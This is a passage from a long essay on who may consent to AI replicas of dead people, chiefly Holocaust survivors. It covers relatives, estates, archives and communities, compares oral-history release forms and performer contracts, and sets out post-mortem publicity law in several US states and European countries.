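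Organ registers are easier to enforce because only a few licensed hospitals perform transplants. Anyone with a laptop and some recordings can clone a voice, so a data register would mainly restrain institutions that already want to behave well. A data donor card could also be too crude, because someone who donates her medical records and messages to research has not agreed to let a company build a talking replica of her.

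Enforcement is the main weakness of wills too. Denise Howell, a technology lawyer, told Axios in *Deepfaked after death* that a clause in a will would inform the family and oblige the executor to carry out the person's wishes as well as possible. But enforcing it could mean expensive lawsuits, especially in American states without clear law on replicas. An executor also has little power over a stranger who makes a replica from public videos.

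Destroying the material a replica would be made from is more reliable. The law article *A Right to Be Left Dead* gives the example of President James Garfield, who destroyed many of his papers during the 79 days he survived after an assassin shot him in July 1881. It proposes a law requiring platforms to offer an easy way to have an entire account deleted at death. This would help someone who wants no replica at all, but not a survivor who wants her testimony kept without her voice being replicated.

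There is also a case against giving recorded wishes too much weight. People write wills with limited information and cannot revise them if circumstances change after they die, which is one reason courts sometimes loosen the conditions a dead owner put on property. A survivor who wrote in 2023 that "no AI may touch my testimony" was probably thinking of fake interviews. Read literally, her instruction would also stop the archive from using AI to clean up the sound or make subtitles for deaf visitors. It seems unlikely that she wanted this, but someone has to decide whether to read her instruction that way.

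### Relatives and the estate

Relatives are the obvious people to ask because they usually knew the person best and suffer most if the replica is cruel or foolish. When fans of the dead singer Qiao Renliang made an avatar of him without asking, his parents said it "exposed scars" (Spitale and Germani, 2025, *The Making of Digital Ghosts*). American law gives some weight to this kind of injury. The Supreme Court refused to release photographs of a White House lawyer's death scene partly because relatives "have a personal stake in honoring and mourning their dead".

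This is a good reason to let relatives object, but a weaker reason to let them consent on the dead person's behalf. The parents had their own complaint because the avatar caused them pain, whether or not their son would have liked it. Relatives may also not know what the person thought. Johnni Medina, a university communications manager, told Axios they feared that if they were murdered, a replica of them might call for the killer's execution. Medina doubted that loved ones would know their views well enough. The fear is plausible because the family of Chris Pelkey, a victim of road rage, has already had a replica of him address his killer in court, though it spoke of forgiveness.

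After a genocide, a victim may have no close relatives left. If a girl was murdered in 1942 along with her parents and brothers, her nearest living relative may be a second cousin who learned her name from a database. The cousin may care about her a great deal but knows no more than the museum about what she would have wanted.

Relatives and friends can also disagree. Harbinja and colleagues imagine a friend who builds a replica from the dead person's public posts. The replica tells stories about an unfaithful spouse, and a relative builds a rival version. The researchers ask whether anyone would have the right to decide which replica portrays the person more accurately. They find European privacy and human rights law poorly suited to the question, since a human rights claim would concern the living relative's private life, not the dead person's character.

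The estate has a practical advantage over the wider family because a museum can find out who controls it, and it can sign a contract or go to court. Spitale and Germani would give heirs or the estate the power to revise, pause or permanently retire a replica, and would treat companies only as custodians. A parent may also be the executor, as Manuel Oliver is for the estate of his son Joaquin, whom a gunman killed at a school in Parkland, Florida, in 2018. According to Axios, being executor gave Oliver the legal right to create an AI version of Joaquin.

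Inheritance rules exist to pass on property, and they can leave the decision to someone who hardly knew the dead person or who needs the money. *A Right to Be Left Dead* describes how agents and publicists run the social media accounts of dead celebrities. The people running Muhammad Ali's account have used it to declare support for Black Lives Matter. Ali may well have agreed, but they chose the words and posted them in his name.

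Before he died in 2014, the comedian Robin Williams put his publicity rights in a trust that forbade commercial use of his name, voice and image for 25 years. After that, the rights pass to a charitable foundation. According to the same article, experts doubt that this will necessarily prevent exploitation, because the charity has legal obligations to manage its assets. A survivor with a one-page will is unlikely to bind successors more securely than Williams, who was wealthy and had good lawyers.

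Legal systems differ over whose claim takes priority. *Encountering the data lives of the dead* (Brickel, 2025) contrasts France, where people can leave directions for their data and name someone to carry them out, with Italy, where relatives and other interested people exercise the dead person's data rights. Brickel notes that when the law treats data as inheritable, heirs may lawfully use it in ways the dead person would have opposed.

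### How a proxy should decide

Once a proxy has been chosen, they still need a standard for making the decision. Doctors and courts have long faced this problem with patients who cannot speak for themselves, and they use two standards. Under *substituted judgement*, the proxy tries to make the choice the patient would have made, even if the proxy thinks it foolish. Under *best interests*, the proxy chooses whatever would be best for the patient. Proxies often fall back on best interests when they have too little evidence of what the patient wanted.

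Substituted judgement is fairly easy to apply to the dead because it needs only evidence about the past. The best-interests standard is harder to apply because comfort, health and future happiness no longer matter. If Pitcher is right, the dead person's interests are the aims she had in life, such as a good name or the success of a cause, but it is hard to see what interests a proxy could protect if Taylor is right.

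The two standards can conflict even when the family agrees on all the facts, as an invented case shows. Marta, the only Jewish inhabitant of her childhood village to survive the war, died in 2011 without ever testifying in public. She left forty cassettes about the village for her grandchildren. A museum near the village wants to use the tapes to build a generative replica that answers visitors in her voice, and it asks her children, Ruth and Daniel, for permission.

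Ruth wants to refuse because she is sure their mother would have said no. Their mother turned down two invitations to speak at schools, saying there was nothing special about her, and she corrected anyone who retold her stories in different words.

Daniel is also sure that their mother would have refused, but he wants to accept. She cared most about people remembering the village, and on the last tape she says that nobody will know the baker's name after she is gone. Daniel thinks she would have refused out of modesty, and that her refusal would have defeated her own purpose.

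Ruth is using substituted judgement and Daniel is using best interests. More evidence about Marta would not settle their disagreement, because they already agree about her. Ruth has the better argument. Marta was entitled to refuse things that would have served her aims, as she did when the schools invited her. If Daniel had secretly filmed her in 2005 for the sake of the village, he would have wronged her, and it would be strange if outliving her gave him the right to override her. He could still ask the museum to display the villagers' names, which would serve Marta's purpose without making her speak.

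Suppose Ruth also cannot bear the thought of her mother's voice talking to strangers. Neither standard applies to her distress, since both are about Marta. It may still be a good reason for the museum to drop the project, but Ruth should present it as her own reason, not her mother's.

The best-interests standard is more useful when nobody can say what the person would have chosen. If Marta had died in 1942 at the age of six, Daniel's question would be the only one left to ask. A proxy could consider whether a replica would protect the truth about her life. A recording of a real survivor talking about her probably would, while a machine that invented her thoughts probably would not.

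### The archive and the community

The archive that holds a survivor's testimony has some claim to decide, because she chose to entrust it with her story. Its staff know the whole interview and what they promised her, and the archive may outlast her family. But the archive is also the party she gave permission to, so letting it decide how far that permission extends would let it set the limits on its own conduct. An archive that needs visitors and donations is an especially poor judge of whether her replica should be used for outreach.

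An archive may refuse to build a replica for its own reasons, since a survivor's consent does not oblige it to build one. But it should need someone else's approval to go beyond what the survivor agreed to.

The Australian Institute of Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander Studies (AIATSIS), Australia's national Indigenous archive, already divides authority in a similar way. Its *Access and Use Policy* (2018) sorts unpublished papers by what people may do with them and whose permission they need. Some papers are closed to anyone without permission, some are open for private study, and some are open for copying but may need the community's permission before publication.

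The community's claim is strongest where its customs already govern how people treat the dead. The AIATSIS website warns Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander visitors that it contains images, sounds and names of people who have died. In many of these communities, though not all, mourning customs restrict saying a dead person's name or showing her picture, sometimes for years. A talking replica could therefore offend people who never met her, and her son's consent would not necessarily make it acceptable. The Australian Museum's *Indigenous Cultural and Intellectual Property* (2019) recognises that its collections belong to ancestors, to First Nations people today and to the young people of the future. If that is right, no individual can give up the whole community's interest.

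Holocaust survivors and their descendants also share a history, and a replica of one can harm the others. A survivor's testimony is partly about people who cannot speak for themselves. If her replica invents a detail about a camp, Holocaust deniers can use the error against everyone who was there.

The comparison with Indigenous communities has limits. Their customs often identify who may speak for the dead, but no council has recognised authority over Holocaust memory. Survivors also disagree. Many objected to Kor's forgiveness of the Nazis, so a community veto might have kept her replica from saying what she most wanted to say. Other survivors have a good claim to influence what a machine invents about shared events, but a weak claim to edit what one of them said about her own life.

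### Sharing the decision among several people

Another approach is to require more than one person to agree. In *Griefbots, Deadbots, Postmortem Avatars* (2024), Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska distinguish three roles. The data donor is the person whose data goes into the replica. The data recipient holds that data after the death, and the service interactant is the intended user. One person can be both recipient and user, as when a daughter uploads her father's messages to talk to a replica of him. Under their principle of mutual consent, both the donor and the user should agree.

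"Griefbots, Deadbots, Postmortem Avatars" illustrates the risk to the donor with an imaginary woman, Bianca, who uses a free app to make a replica of her dead grandmother, Laura. While Bianca is cooking Laura's carbonara recipe, the replica advises her to order the dish from a delivery company instead. Laura would never have said this. Bianca knew Laura well and may reasonably have thought that she would not mind a replica, but that did not give the app's company permission to use it for advertising.

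Despite the principle's name, Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska would let companies make some replicas without the donor's consent. They think banning these replicas would be unworkable, partly because companies would find it very hard to verify consent. They suggest the app ask the recipient whether the dead person ever talked about how they wanted to be remembered, or left instructions about their belongings. In effect, this would encourage the recipient to use substituted judgement, but nobody would check the result.

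Spitale and Germani set stricter conditions. An ethically acceptable replica, on their account, would meet all of these:

- the person made an informed decision to have it while alive;
- everyone who uses it has chosen to, knowing what it is;
- it draws only on data that the person provided and agreed to let it use;
- it makes its artificial nature unmistakable;
- it serves to preserve a legacy or support grief, and not to sell, persuade politically or stand in for someone in legal proceedings;
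- it is mainly for private use;
- the person's heirs or estate control it; and
- it doesn't invent memories or develop beyond limits the person set.

Kor's existing replica meets several of these conditions. She chose to record it, and it plays only her own answers. But anyone can question it online, and the USC Shoah Foundation, not her heirs, runs it. This mismatch seems to be a problem with the conditions more than with the replica. Spitale and Germani are mainly concerned with families who talk to their dead in private, whereas Kor wanted to reach strangers. Her own decision about the audience should count for more than a general preference for privacy.

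Their first condition implies that if someone left no permission, nobody else can give it. The argument for this rule is that silence is not consent, especially from people who died before they could have imagined a replica. But the rule also treats silence as refusal, so it would forbid a widower from making a chatbot from his wife's letters even if she would have been delighted. The rule is easier to defend for museums, because a museum that cannot build a replica of a murdered child can still show her photograph, read from her letters or play the testimony of a survivor who knew her.

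### Biography, drama and historical distance

At the other extreme, someone might say that a replica of a dead person needs nobody's permission. Writers have long portrayed the dead without asking. Shakespeare made up most of what Caesar says in *Julius Caesar*, and it seems absurd to say he needed consent from Caesar or a descendant. A biographer of Josef Mengele does not need his family's approval, and we would know less about his crimes if she did. *A Right to Be Left Dead* points out that rights holders tend to authorise portrayals that fit a dead celebrity's public image and avoid those that challenge it. A general consent requirement could therefore let families veto criticism.

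Unlike a play or a biography, a replica has the dead person's own face and voice, so viewers may take its words as evidence of what that person thought. Theatre audiences know that the actor playing Caesar is not Caesar. The makers of a documentary about the chef Anthony Bourdain used a synthetic copy of his voice for lines he had never spoken, and did not tell audiences. Few people would have minded if an actor had read the lines.

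A clear label removes much of this difference, so a labelled, scripted replica of Caesar seems no worse than the play. A generative replica also differs in that it will answer almost anything, and a label does less to resolve this. A biographer decides what to claim about her subject, and critics can hold her to it. But when a schoolboy asks a survivor's replica about last week's election, no author has considered whether the survivor would have given the replica's answer.

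These are differences of degree, since a novelist who published a first-person memoir under a real survivor's name, with invented scenes of her brother's death, would also face objections. Biographers are expected to cite evidence, and playwrights can rely on audiences to recognise fiction. These conventions protect the dead to some extent without anyone's consent. Conventions for replicas are not yet as well established, so consent matters more for them.

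Caesar also differs from most survivors because he is long dead and famous. Either may be enough to remove the need for permission. Historians publish the private letters of obscure Romans without hesitation, which suggests that time can be enough. Satirists mock living and recently dead presidents, so a public role can also be enough, at least for satire. Neither reason applies to a woman who died five years ago and was known only for her testimony.

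Several of the claims in this section weaken over time. The people who loved the dead person die too, and *A Right to Be Left Dead* notes that relatives become less likely to suffer serious distress as the years pass. Evidence of what the person wanted also becomes harder to find, while historians and artists still want to use her story.

On Pitcher's account, however, the harm itself does not fade. Caesar cared about his reputation and wrote a flattering history of his own wars. If lies about him in a speech the year he died frustrated his desire for a good name, lies in a play sixteen centuries later would have done so too. Asking for his consent is absurd, but perhaps only because his claim is now too weak to outweigh ours and nobody is left to speak for him.

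*A Right to Be Left Dead* proposes that control over replicas of dead performers should end after twenty years, roughly a generation. It argues that culture renews itself when young artists react against their elders, and that longer rights would keep the same stars in circulation for decades. This argument is sensible for singers and actors but has little to do with testimony. Under a twenty-year rule, control over Kor's replica would end in 2039, when people who knew her will still be alive and Holocaust deniers will still be looking for mistakes. A better test would be whether anyone who knew the survivor is still alive. Even this test would not suit every community, because a claim that includes ancestors and future generations, like the one the Australian Museum recognises, continues after everyone who knew the person has died.

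### Who may withdraw a dead person's consent

Each answer to the question of who decides has a consequence for withdrawal.

| Whose decision counts | Who may withdraw consent after the death | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The person, through recorded wishes | Only someone she named, or nobody; her consent may also have an end date | She cannot respond to new circumstances |
| Relatives | The relatives | They may disagree |
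| The estate | Whoever now holds the rights, within any contract already signed | It may profit from continuing |
| The archive | The archive | It would be supervising itself |
| The community | Whoever the community recognises as its representative | There may be no such person |
| Nobody, because only the person could consent | Nobody | A consent she gave could last indefinitely |
| Nobody, because no permission is needed | There is no consent to withdraw | Living people can object only to harms of their own |

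A proxy's power to withdraw consent also depends on which standard applies. Under substituted judgement, a daughter may withdraw her mother's consent only if her mother would have done so. Under best interests, she may withdraw it if the replica has begun to damage what her mother cared about, for example because a software update makes it invent stories.

A replica can often be turned off without anyone withdrawing consent. Consent permits a museum to show a replica but doesn't oblige it to, so the museum can turn it off if it is expensive, inaccurate or upsetting to the family. Cases are harder when the dead person wanted the replica to continue. Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska imagine Henry, a dying man who secretly creates a replica of himself for his children and grandchildren and pays for twenty years in advance. After the funeral, his son ignores the invitation and receives a stream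 of reminders. His daughter talks to the replica every day until it exhausts her. When she asks the company to deactivate it, the company refuses because its contract was with Henry.

Because using a replica requires mutual consent, both children may stop using it, and the company should never have contacted them without asking. That alone doesn't mean they may delete it if a grandchild wants to keep talking to it. Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska also recommend that companies retire a replica when recipients ask, and automatically after a long period without use. This would limit Henry's control over his family, but they never agreed to what he arranged.

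A dispute over a replica in a museum is more likely to come from a survivor's relatives than from visitors, who can walk away. Suppose a son dislikes seeing his mother's recorded answers in a gallery, although she agreed to the display and gave nobody the authority to end it. The museum might move the screen or tell him when it will be on, but his dislike does not withdraw her consent. He would have a much stronger case if a political party she despised had taken over the museum, because she would probably have withdrawn her consent herself.

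## What release forms and replica contracts permit

A museum that can no longer ask a survivor about a new use usually consults her release form first. Signed releases are rarely public, but several institutions publish their blank forms.

### The USC Shoah Foundation's release

The USC Shoah Foundation's *Interviewee Release Agreement* (2012) is two pages long, including the signatures. It begins with the Foundation's goals, which include giving the widest possible access to the archive and developing educational products for schools and universities. "Consistent with these purposes", the Foundation may use the interview edited or unedited, alone or combined with other material, in print, audio or video, on computers, or in "any other medium now known or created in the future".

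The interviewee gives the Foundation the worldwide copyright in the interview and all other rights to it. She also lets the Foundation translate the interview and use her name, likeness, voice, biography and any photographs or documents she supplies. These permissions last forever and pass to the Foundation's successors. The Foundation may license the interview to others in any medium, but only for projects it believes have educational or historical value. The interviewee may still write books, make films and give other interviews about her life.

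The form does not mention synthetic speech, and the only alterations it covers are editing, translating and combining the interview with other material. It has no clause on advertising, fundraising or withdrawal. Her only choice on the form is whether the Foundation may give her name and address to other organisations.

The USC Shoah Foundation already held nearly 52,000 testimonies when it issued this form and now holds nearly 55,000, so most interviewees must have signed something earlier, and the form doesn't establish what they agreed to. The Foundation's *Release Agreement* page still offers the 2012 version, which covers interviews for the Visual History Archive, its main collection of filmed life stories. Pinchas Gutter and Eva Kor may have signed a different agreement for Dimensions in Testimony, but no such agreement appears to be public.

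### Whether the form covers a cloned voice reading a new script

Suppose that Hanna, the invented survivor whose museum had five proposals for her clip, had signed this form, and that the archive now wants to use a clone of her voice to read a new script to schoolchildren.

The archive's lawyer could argue that the words about future media cover later inventions such as voice cloning. Hanna licensed her voice and likeness as well as the interview, and the lawyer could argue that these words must permit something beyond use of the interview itself. The archive is allowed to combine the interview with other materials, which might include a script, and a lesson for schoolchildren is clearly educational.

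The problem with this argument is that the archive may put only *the interview* into a new medium. The film is still the interview when shown in a virtual-reality headset, but a sentence Hanna never spoke is not part of the interview in any medium. The archive may use her voice only "in connection with the uses and media described above", and those are all uses of the interview. On this reading, the separate mention of her voice and likeness still has a purpose, since it lets the archive print her portrait in a catalogue or play her voice on the radio. Under the form, the Foundation also obtains "only the rights to this particular videotaped interview". That wording is mainly meant to reassure Hanna that she may tell her story elsewhere, but it is hard to reconcile with a right to write new testimony for her.

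The form therefore probably does not permit the new script, although its wording is loose enough that a court might disagree. The archive would have a better case for a Spanish translation in Hanna's cloned voice, because she expressly allowed translation and the use of her voice. Training a language model on the interview might count as a computer-based use, but that would not cover any speech the model later generated in her voice.

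A fundraising advertisement made from a real clip raises the separate question of whether raising money is consistent with the USC Shoah Foundation's stated purposes. The Foundation's *Individual Release Form*, written for a student video project, expressly allows derivative works and use in "advertising and promotional materials". The student also waives any right to inspect or approve the result. The Foundation evidently knew how to ask for promotional rights, but it did not ask survivors for them in the 2012 form. This is only weak evidence that survivors did not grant them, because different people may have drafted the two forms.

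### What the Foundation lets other people do

The USC Shoah Foundation allows visitors to its online archive much less than it allows itself. Its *Terms of Use* (2026) limit visitors to personal, educational and non-commercial use and forbid derivative works. Anything beyond fair use (the limited copying that copyright law allows without permission) requires the Foundation's written permission, which it can refuse for any reason. A company that cloned a survivor's voice from the site to sell a product would almost certainly break these terms. But the terms exclude third-party beneficiaries, so the survivor's daughter probably could not sue the company for breaking them. She would have to rely on the Foundation to enforce the terms, or on rights that do not depend on a contract.

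Filmmakers and institutions can apply for a licence. The USC Shoah Foundation's *Online Access* page lists a processing fee of $200, plus $100 for a low-resolution copy of an interview, and advises allowing at least eight weeks. An institution that wants a whole collection must describe its goals and audience, how it will make the testimonies accessible and how it chose them. None of the questions is about altering the footage, though the licence may cover that.

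The USC Shoah Foundation's terms allow relatives to receive a copy of an interview for personal, non-commercial use. They can put it on their own website if they notify the Foundation in advance and display its copyright notice. They may not combine a publicly shown interview with falsehoods that could damage someone's reputation, and the Foundation can revoke the permission. A survivor's son who wants to build a public replica of his mother would therefore need the Foundation's agreement to use its recording, even if he was sure she would have approved.

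### Other archives and their policies on AI

The Fortunoff Video Archive at Yale holds more than 4,400 recordings of Holocaust witnesses. Survivors helped to found the project that became the archive, and Naron (2026) writes in *Das Fortunoff Video Archive for Holocaust Testimonies* that its rules for ethical use are closely tied to its acceptance among survivors. According to Cooper Union Library's *About the Fortunoff Archive*, viewers must request access and watch from an approved site or through its network. The archive also releases excerpts for publications and other uses, but permission to view a testimony does not include permission to publish or reuse it, as EHRI's *Fortunoff Video Archive for Holocaust Testimonies* explains. These rules apply to researchers and do not show what permissions the survivors themselves gave.

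Broad grants are common in oral history generally. Columbia University Libraries' *Oral History Agreement* (2018), a sample form, licenses any use of the interview in any medium for as long as copyright lasts. The licence is non-exclusive, so speakers can give the same rights to someone else. Women's League for Conservative Judaism's *Oral History Interview Release* (2024) instead lists purposes, such as research, teaching, broadcasting, exhibition and "Migration to new technology". Because the speaker is giving permission to copy the recording, the last of these more naturally means something like moving a cassette to a digital file, though it could be read to cover voice cloning. Other purposes might also be covered, because the permission is for purposes "including" those listed.

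Neither the Shoah Foundation nor Fortunoff appears to have published a policy on generative AI. Other archives have begun to publish them, mainly because AI companies want their collections as training data. The Rockefeller Archive Center refuses to sell or trade its holdings for this purpose. The University of Virginia and 11 other universities have issued a joint statement on AI companies' requests for their collections. *Tulane Libraries joins coalition setting standards for AI access to archival material*, in The Tulane Hullabaloo, reports that some of these requests have been for oral histories.

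Virginia's own protocol, which Minturn describes in *Protecting what remains*, distinguishes AI systems by whether the archive can withdraw its material. Nobody can realistically remove an item from a general-purpose model after training, so the protocol bars these models unless the archive can trace and credit each item and has an enforceable right to stop further use. It generally permits systems that look up documents without training on them.

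This distinction protects the archive's control over its files better than a survivor's control over her words. A replica that looked up Hanna's testimony and composed an answer in her voice could meet Virginia's test, because the archive could switch it off and would still hold the source material. Under the protocol, archives should also honour the commitments they made to donors, so a clear promise to Hanna that nobody would invent words for her would rule the replica out.

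### StoryFile's terms and public assurances

StoryFile records people answering questions so that others can talk to the recordings later. Walden and Marrison note that the company's leaders had earlier worked on Holocaust testimony, and that it encourages ordinary people to record themselves before they die. The contract its participants sign is not public. An article in the NYU Journal of Intellectual Property & Entertainment Law discusses what could go wrong under an unsuitable contract. An employee might record answers for a company through StoryFile's business product, then resign over the company's conduct and find that the recording still promotes it. The article also discusses a replica of the survivor Aaron Elster, but that replica belongs to Dimensions in Testimony, so StoryFile's terms can't be inferred from it.

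Organisations sometimes explain publicly how a replica works without publishing the agreement behind it. The Blue Card, a charity for Holocaust survivors in need, helped develop an interactive replica of the survivor Sonia Warshawski. The charity's head wrote in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the system retrieves answers and does not generate them, and that it stops if Warshawski never answered the question. This is a welcome assurance about the present design, but a later director could still change the software unless Warshawski's agreement contained the same limit.

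### What performers have negotiated

Film studios want replicas for some of the same reasons museums do, and performers have had lawyers and a union to negotiate the terms. The settlement of the 2023 actors' strike included terms on AI. According to the National Law Review, the settlement influenced California's AB 2602, now section 927 of the state's Labor Code.

The law covers highly realistic, computer-generated representations of an identifiable person's voice or likeness. Cozen O'Connor's *New California AI Laws Protect Against Unauthorized Use of AI Replicas* quotes the definition, which applies only if the person did not give the performance or if someone materially altered its fundamental character. Gutter's recorded-answer replica probably falls outside this definition because he gave every answer himself.

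A contract clause that allows a digital replica is unenforceable under section 927 if all of these are true:

- the replica would do work that the person would otherwise have done in person;
- the clause lacks a "reasonably specific description" of the intended uses; and
- the person had neither a lawyer who negotiated the replica rights, with the commercial terms set out clearly in a signed document, nor a union whose collective agreement expressly covers replicas.

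A vague clause can remain enforceable if the performer had the right kind of lawyer or union, or if the uses are consistent with the contract and with the fundamental character of the original recording. For example, a studio might use an actor's replica to repair a line of dialogue in the film she signed up for, but using it in a car advertisement would be harder to justify. The law applies to new performances recorded from 1 January 2025, so it can affect a clause signed years earlier.

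The performers' union, SAG-AFTRA, has negotiated more detailed rules for its members. Its 2025 contracts for commercials normally require producers to give 48 hours' notice before work on creating or using a replica (DLA Piper, 2025). According to SAG-AFTRA, producers also need a performer's consent to train AI on her data.

The union's video game agreement comes closest to addressing generative replicas. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Inside the New SAG-AFTRA Interactive Media Agreement* explains that an employer seeking consent must disclose whether the replica will generate speech in real time, as a chatbot does, and whether the work involves sensitive content such as racial slurs. For most uses, the employer can't obtain consent for future games when it first hires a performer and must ask for it later. Within 90 days of a game's release, the employer must report which characters used a replica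 and how it calculated the performer's pay. A survivor would benefit from similar rules, because agreeing to record answers would not commit her to a chatbot, and she would learn how the museum had used her likeness.

Under the union's 2023 film and television agreement, consent that a performer gave while alive continued after death by default, unless its terms limited it. If she had given none, the producer had to ask her authorised representative, or the union if the producer could not find one. Members have since ratified a 2026 agreement with stronger replica protections, by 91.4 percent, Screen Daily reports. The 2023 default is workable for actors, whose agents can negotiate a limit in advance. It would suit survivors less well, since a survivor who didn't think to set a limit would leave the museum with permission that never expired.

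### Talent-show releases

Some performers sign releases at least as broad as the Shoah Foundation's. Contestants on *America's Got Talent* grant rights to their likeness forever, including in media not yet invented. In a 2026 note in a New York University law journal, *How the Right of Publicity, Privacy, and Personhood Should Guide Judicial Skepticism*, Mundy-Jackson asks what would happen if the holder of such rights used them to make deepfakes or sold them to someone who did.

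The right of publicity is the right to control commercial use of one's name, voice or likeness. Courts usually treat it as property, which suggests that people can sell it like any other asset. Mundy-Jackson argues that this analogy is incomplete, because even the owner of a perpetual licence to a basketball player's image cannot stop journalists from writing about the player. Mundy-Jackson compares publicity rights with rights over biological material, which courts have often restricted because the material is so closely connected to the person. The note concludes that a perpetual licence to make deepfakes affects personhood as well as commerce, and that courts should refuse to enforce one until legislators have decided what to allow.

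Judges may not adopt this proposal. If they did, nobody would lose control of her face forever through a clause she barely noticed. But the proposal could defeat the wishes of someone who knew exactly what she wanted. If Kor had carefully licensed a museum to use her cloned voice for a particular script, her heirs might be able to block that use by arguing that courts should not enforce such licences. California's approach is better in this respect because a specific clause can remain enforceable.

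### Whether these protections reach an unpaid witness

The union's agreements would not help Hanna, because they cover performers' work for the producers that sign them, and she was a volunteer at a museum.

Section 927 probably does not protect Hanna, though it may seem more promising because it applies to agreements for "personal or professional services" and does not expressly require payment. Her lawyer could argue that answering questions on camera for five days is a personal service, and that the replica replaces visits she would have made to schools. The museum would reply that she gave it rights to a recording and did not agree to work for it. After her death, it would also have a strong argument that the replica no longer replaces work she would otherwise have done in person. Yet the reasons for the law apply to her at least as well as to an actor, because she signed a standard form,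 very likely without a lawyer, and could not have predicted what the technology would do.

Mundy-Jackson's argument could apply more easily to survivors because it concerns rights in a person's identity and does not depend on employment. Until a court accepts it, a survivor has to rely mainly on the wording of her release and on general law.

### What a more specific release would contain

A museum can choose to give survivors the protection that performers bargained for. The table compares the Foundation's 2012 form with what a release written to that standard could contain.

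| Matter | The 2012 form | A more specific release |
|---|---|---|
| Technique | Any medium, including future ones | Separate choices for replaying clips, translating them in a cloned voice, reading new scripts and generating answers live |
| New words | Not mentioned | Who may write them, and who must approve them |
| Purpose | Access and education | Separate choices for exhibitions, schools, publicity and fundraising |
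| Sensitive subjects | No limits | Subjects the replica must avoid |
| Other organisations | Successors, and licensees whose projects the Foundation values | Named partners or a test for choosing them, and whether anyone may train AI on the recording |
| Duration | Forever | A date for review or expiry |
| Withdrawal | Not mentioned | How she can withdraw, and who can do so after her death |
| Reporting | None | Regular notice of how the museum has used the replica |

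Hanna's release might have included this clause: "The museum may play Spanish translations of my recorded answers in a copy of my voice, in its galleries and school lessons, until 2040. It may not make my voice say anything else." She could have understood this without knowing how voice cloning works, and a curator could apply it without guessing what she meant.

Specific wording also has drawbacks. Hanna's release would not cover a technique that nobody foresaw in 2016, even if she would have loved it, and after her death the museum could not ask her for new consent as a games company can ask an actor. She could reduce this problem by naming someone to decide about new techniques. Requiring every family to approve would work less well. Participants in Walden and Marrison's workshops pointed out that archives often can't find relatives, and that the same few stories might circulate if only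 survivors with active families could appear in new projects.

### What a signature shows

Even a well-drafted release proves only that someone signed it. Walden and Marrison report that archives tend to ask for "general copyright" consent, which legally lets them use a testimony as they wish. They add that survivors eager to tell their stories don't always realise what this could mean. Workshop participants recommended going through the agreement with the survivor face to face. A note of that conversation would be better evidence of what she understood than her signature.

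The wording of each choice matters too. Many institutions have added a separate box for social media, but a survivor who ticks it may be thinking of her grandchildren seeing a clip on Facebook. Walden and Marrison raise the possibility of asking instead whether she accepts that strangers may put her testimony into a new context. The museum would learn more about her wishes from this question, which would still make sense after today's platforms have closed.

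An institution may also have promised to do less than its form allows. The 2012 form permits editing, but the USC Shoah Foundation has promised not to edit Dimensions in Testimony answers. If a survivor signed a form that permits editing but was promised that her answers would not be edited, altering them might be legal even though she had not agreed to it. The Foundation also uses formal agreements with museums to control how they present the replicas.

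European data protection law has made the vocabulary more confusing by giving "consent" a technical meaning that is awkward for archives. According to Walden and Marrison, the British Library therefore no longer uses the word on its forms. The Oral History Society advises against relying on consent as the legal basis for holding interviews. A European archive may thus have a legal basis other than consent for keeping a testimony, but it still has to find out whether the speaker would have accepted a replica.

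Some survivors have told archives that they do not want their testimony in a particular new museum because they disapprove of its plans. A general copyright release would legally allow the archive to lend the recordings anyway. If the museum later changes its plans, the archive has to judge whether the survivors' objections still apply, and the release will not record their reasons.

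## What the law requires after death

A release form binds the people who signed it and whoever takes over their rights. If the form doesn't cover a new use, or the person never signed one, the museum needs to know whether the law lets anyone else forbid the use. Laws on this vary widely. In Indiana, heirs can control the use of a dead person's face in advertising for a century after the death, while in England heirs have no equivalent right.

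### Property and dignity

Under the property model, a person's name, voice and likeness are an asset that passes by will, contract or inheritance. The new owners can license or sell it, and it usually expires after a fixed number of years. American rights of publicity mostly follow this model once the person has died.

Under the dignity model, relatives can object when someone degrades or misrepresents the dead person, but they have no rights to sell. The best-known German case concerned Klaus Mann's novel *Mephisto*, about an actor who prospers under the Nazis. Readers recognised the actor as Gustaf Gründgens, and after Gründgens died in 1963, his adopted son sued to stop publication. In 1971 the Federal Constitutional Court let a ban on the novel stand. It held that the duty to protect human dignity continues after death, but that the need for protection weakens as memories of the person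 fade.

A country can use both models. In 1999 Germany's Federal Court of Justice allowed Marlene Dietrich's daughter to claim damages from a producer who had used the actress's name and picture on merchandise. The court treated the commercial part of Dietrich's personality rights as inheritable, and later limited protection of that part to ten years after death.

American courts give the dignity of the dead much less weight. *A Right to Be Left Dead* quotes one court as holding that after death "there is no extant reputation to injure". Rhode Island allows claims over defamatory obituaries, but only those published within three months of the death. Relatives have successfully sued publishers of photographs showing the aftermath of a death, but not publishers of embarrassing pictures from earlier in the person's life. Consumer protection law still applies, because the people a false endorsement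 misleads are alive, but the article argues that audiences are less likely to rely on an endorsement from a dead person. An American family therefore usually needs a property right to stop a replica.

### The main rules compared

The table gives the position by default, when the dead person left no contract that already settles the use.

| Place | Who may authorise | How long after death | Uses that need permission | Main exemptions |
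|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Whoever received the right by contract, trust or will; otherwise spouse, children and grandchildren, then parents | 70 years | Merchandise and advertising; realistic replicas in audiovisual works and sound recordings | News, comment, scholarship, satire; documentary and historical portrayals that do not pass as authentic |
| New York | Whoever received the right; otherwise certain relatives | 40 years, for deaths from 29 May 2021 | Merchandise and advertising; replicas of professional performers | News, satire, documentary and historical works; educational works under the advertising rule |
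| Tennessee | Heirs or whoever holds the right | 10 years, then while commercial use continues | Advertising and fundraising; knowingly publishing an unauthorised voice or likeness | News, comment, scholarship, satire, many portrayals of the person as themselves |
| Louisiana | Whoever holds the right | 50 years | Commercial use, including replicas | Non-commercial use |
| Indiana | Whoever received the right; otherwise heirs holding at least half of it | 100 years | Products, advertising and fundraising | Books, films, broadcasts, fine art, news, topics of public interest |
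| United States (bill, not law) | Heirs or whoever holds the right, in writing | 10 years, renewable up to 70 | Making any realistic replica public | News, documentary, scholarship, satire; many archives; non-commercial education |
| Germany | Spouse or partner and children; otherwise parents | 10 years for images; longer for serious attacks on dignity | Publishing or displaying a recognisable image | Contemporary history and some art, unless relatives' legitimate interests outweigh them |
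| Denmark (2025 draft) | The person, then presumably her heirs | 50 years | Making a realistic digital imitation public | Satire, parody and social criticism |
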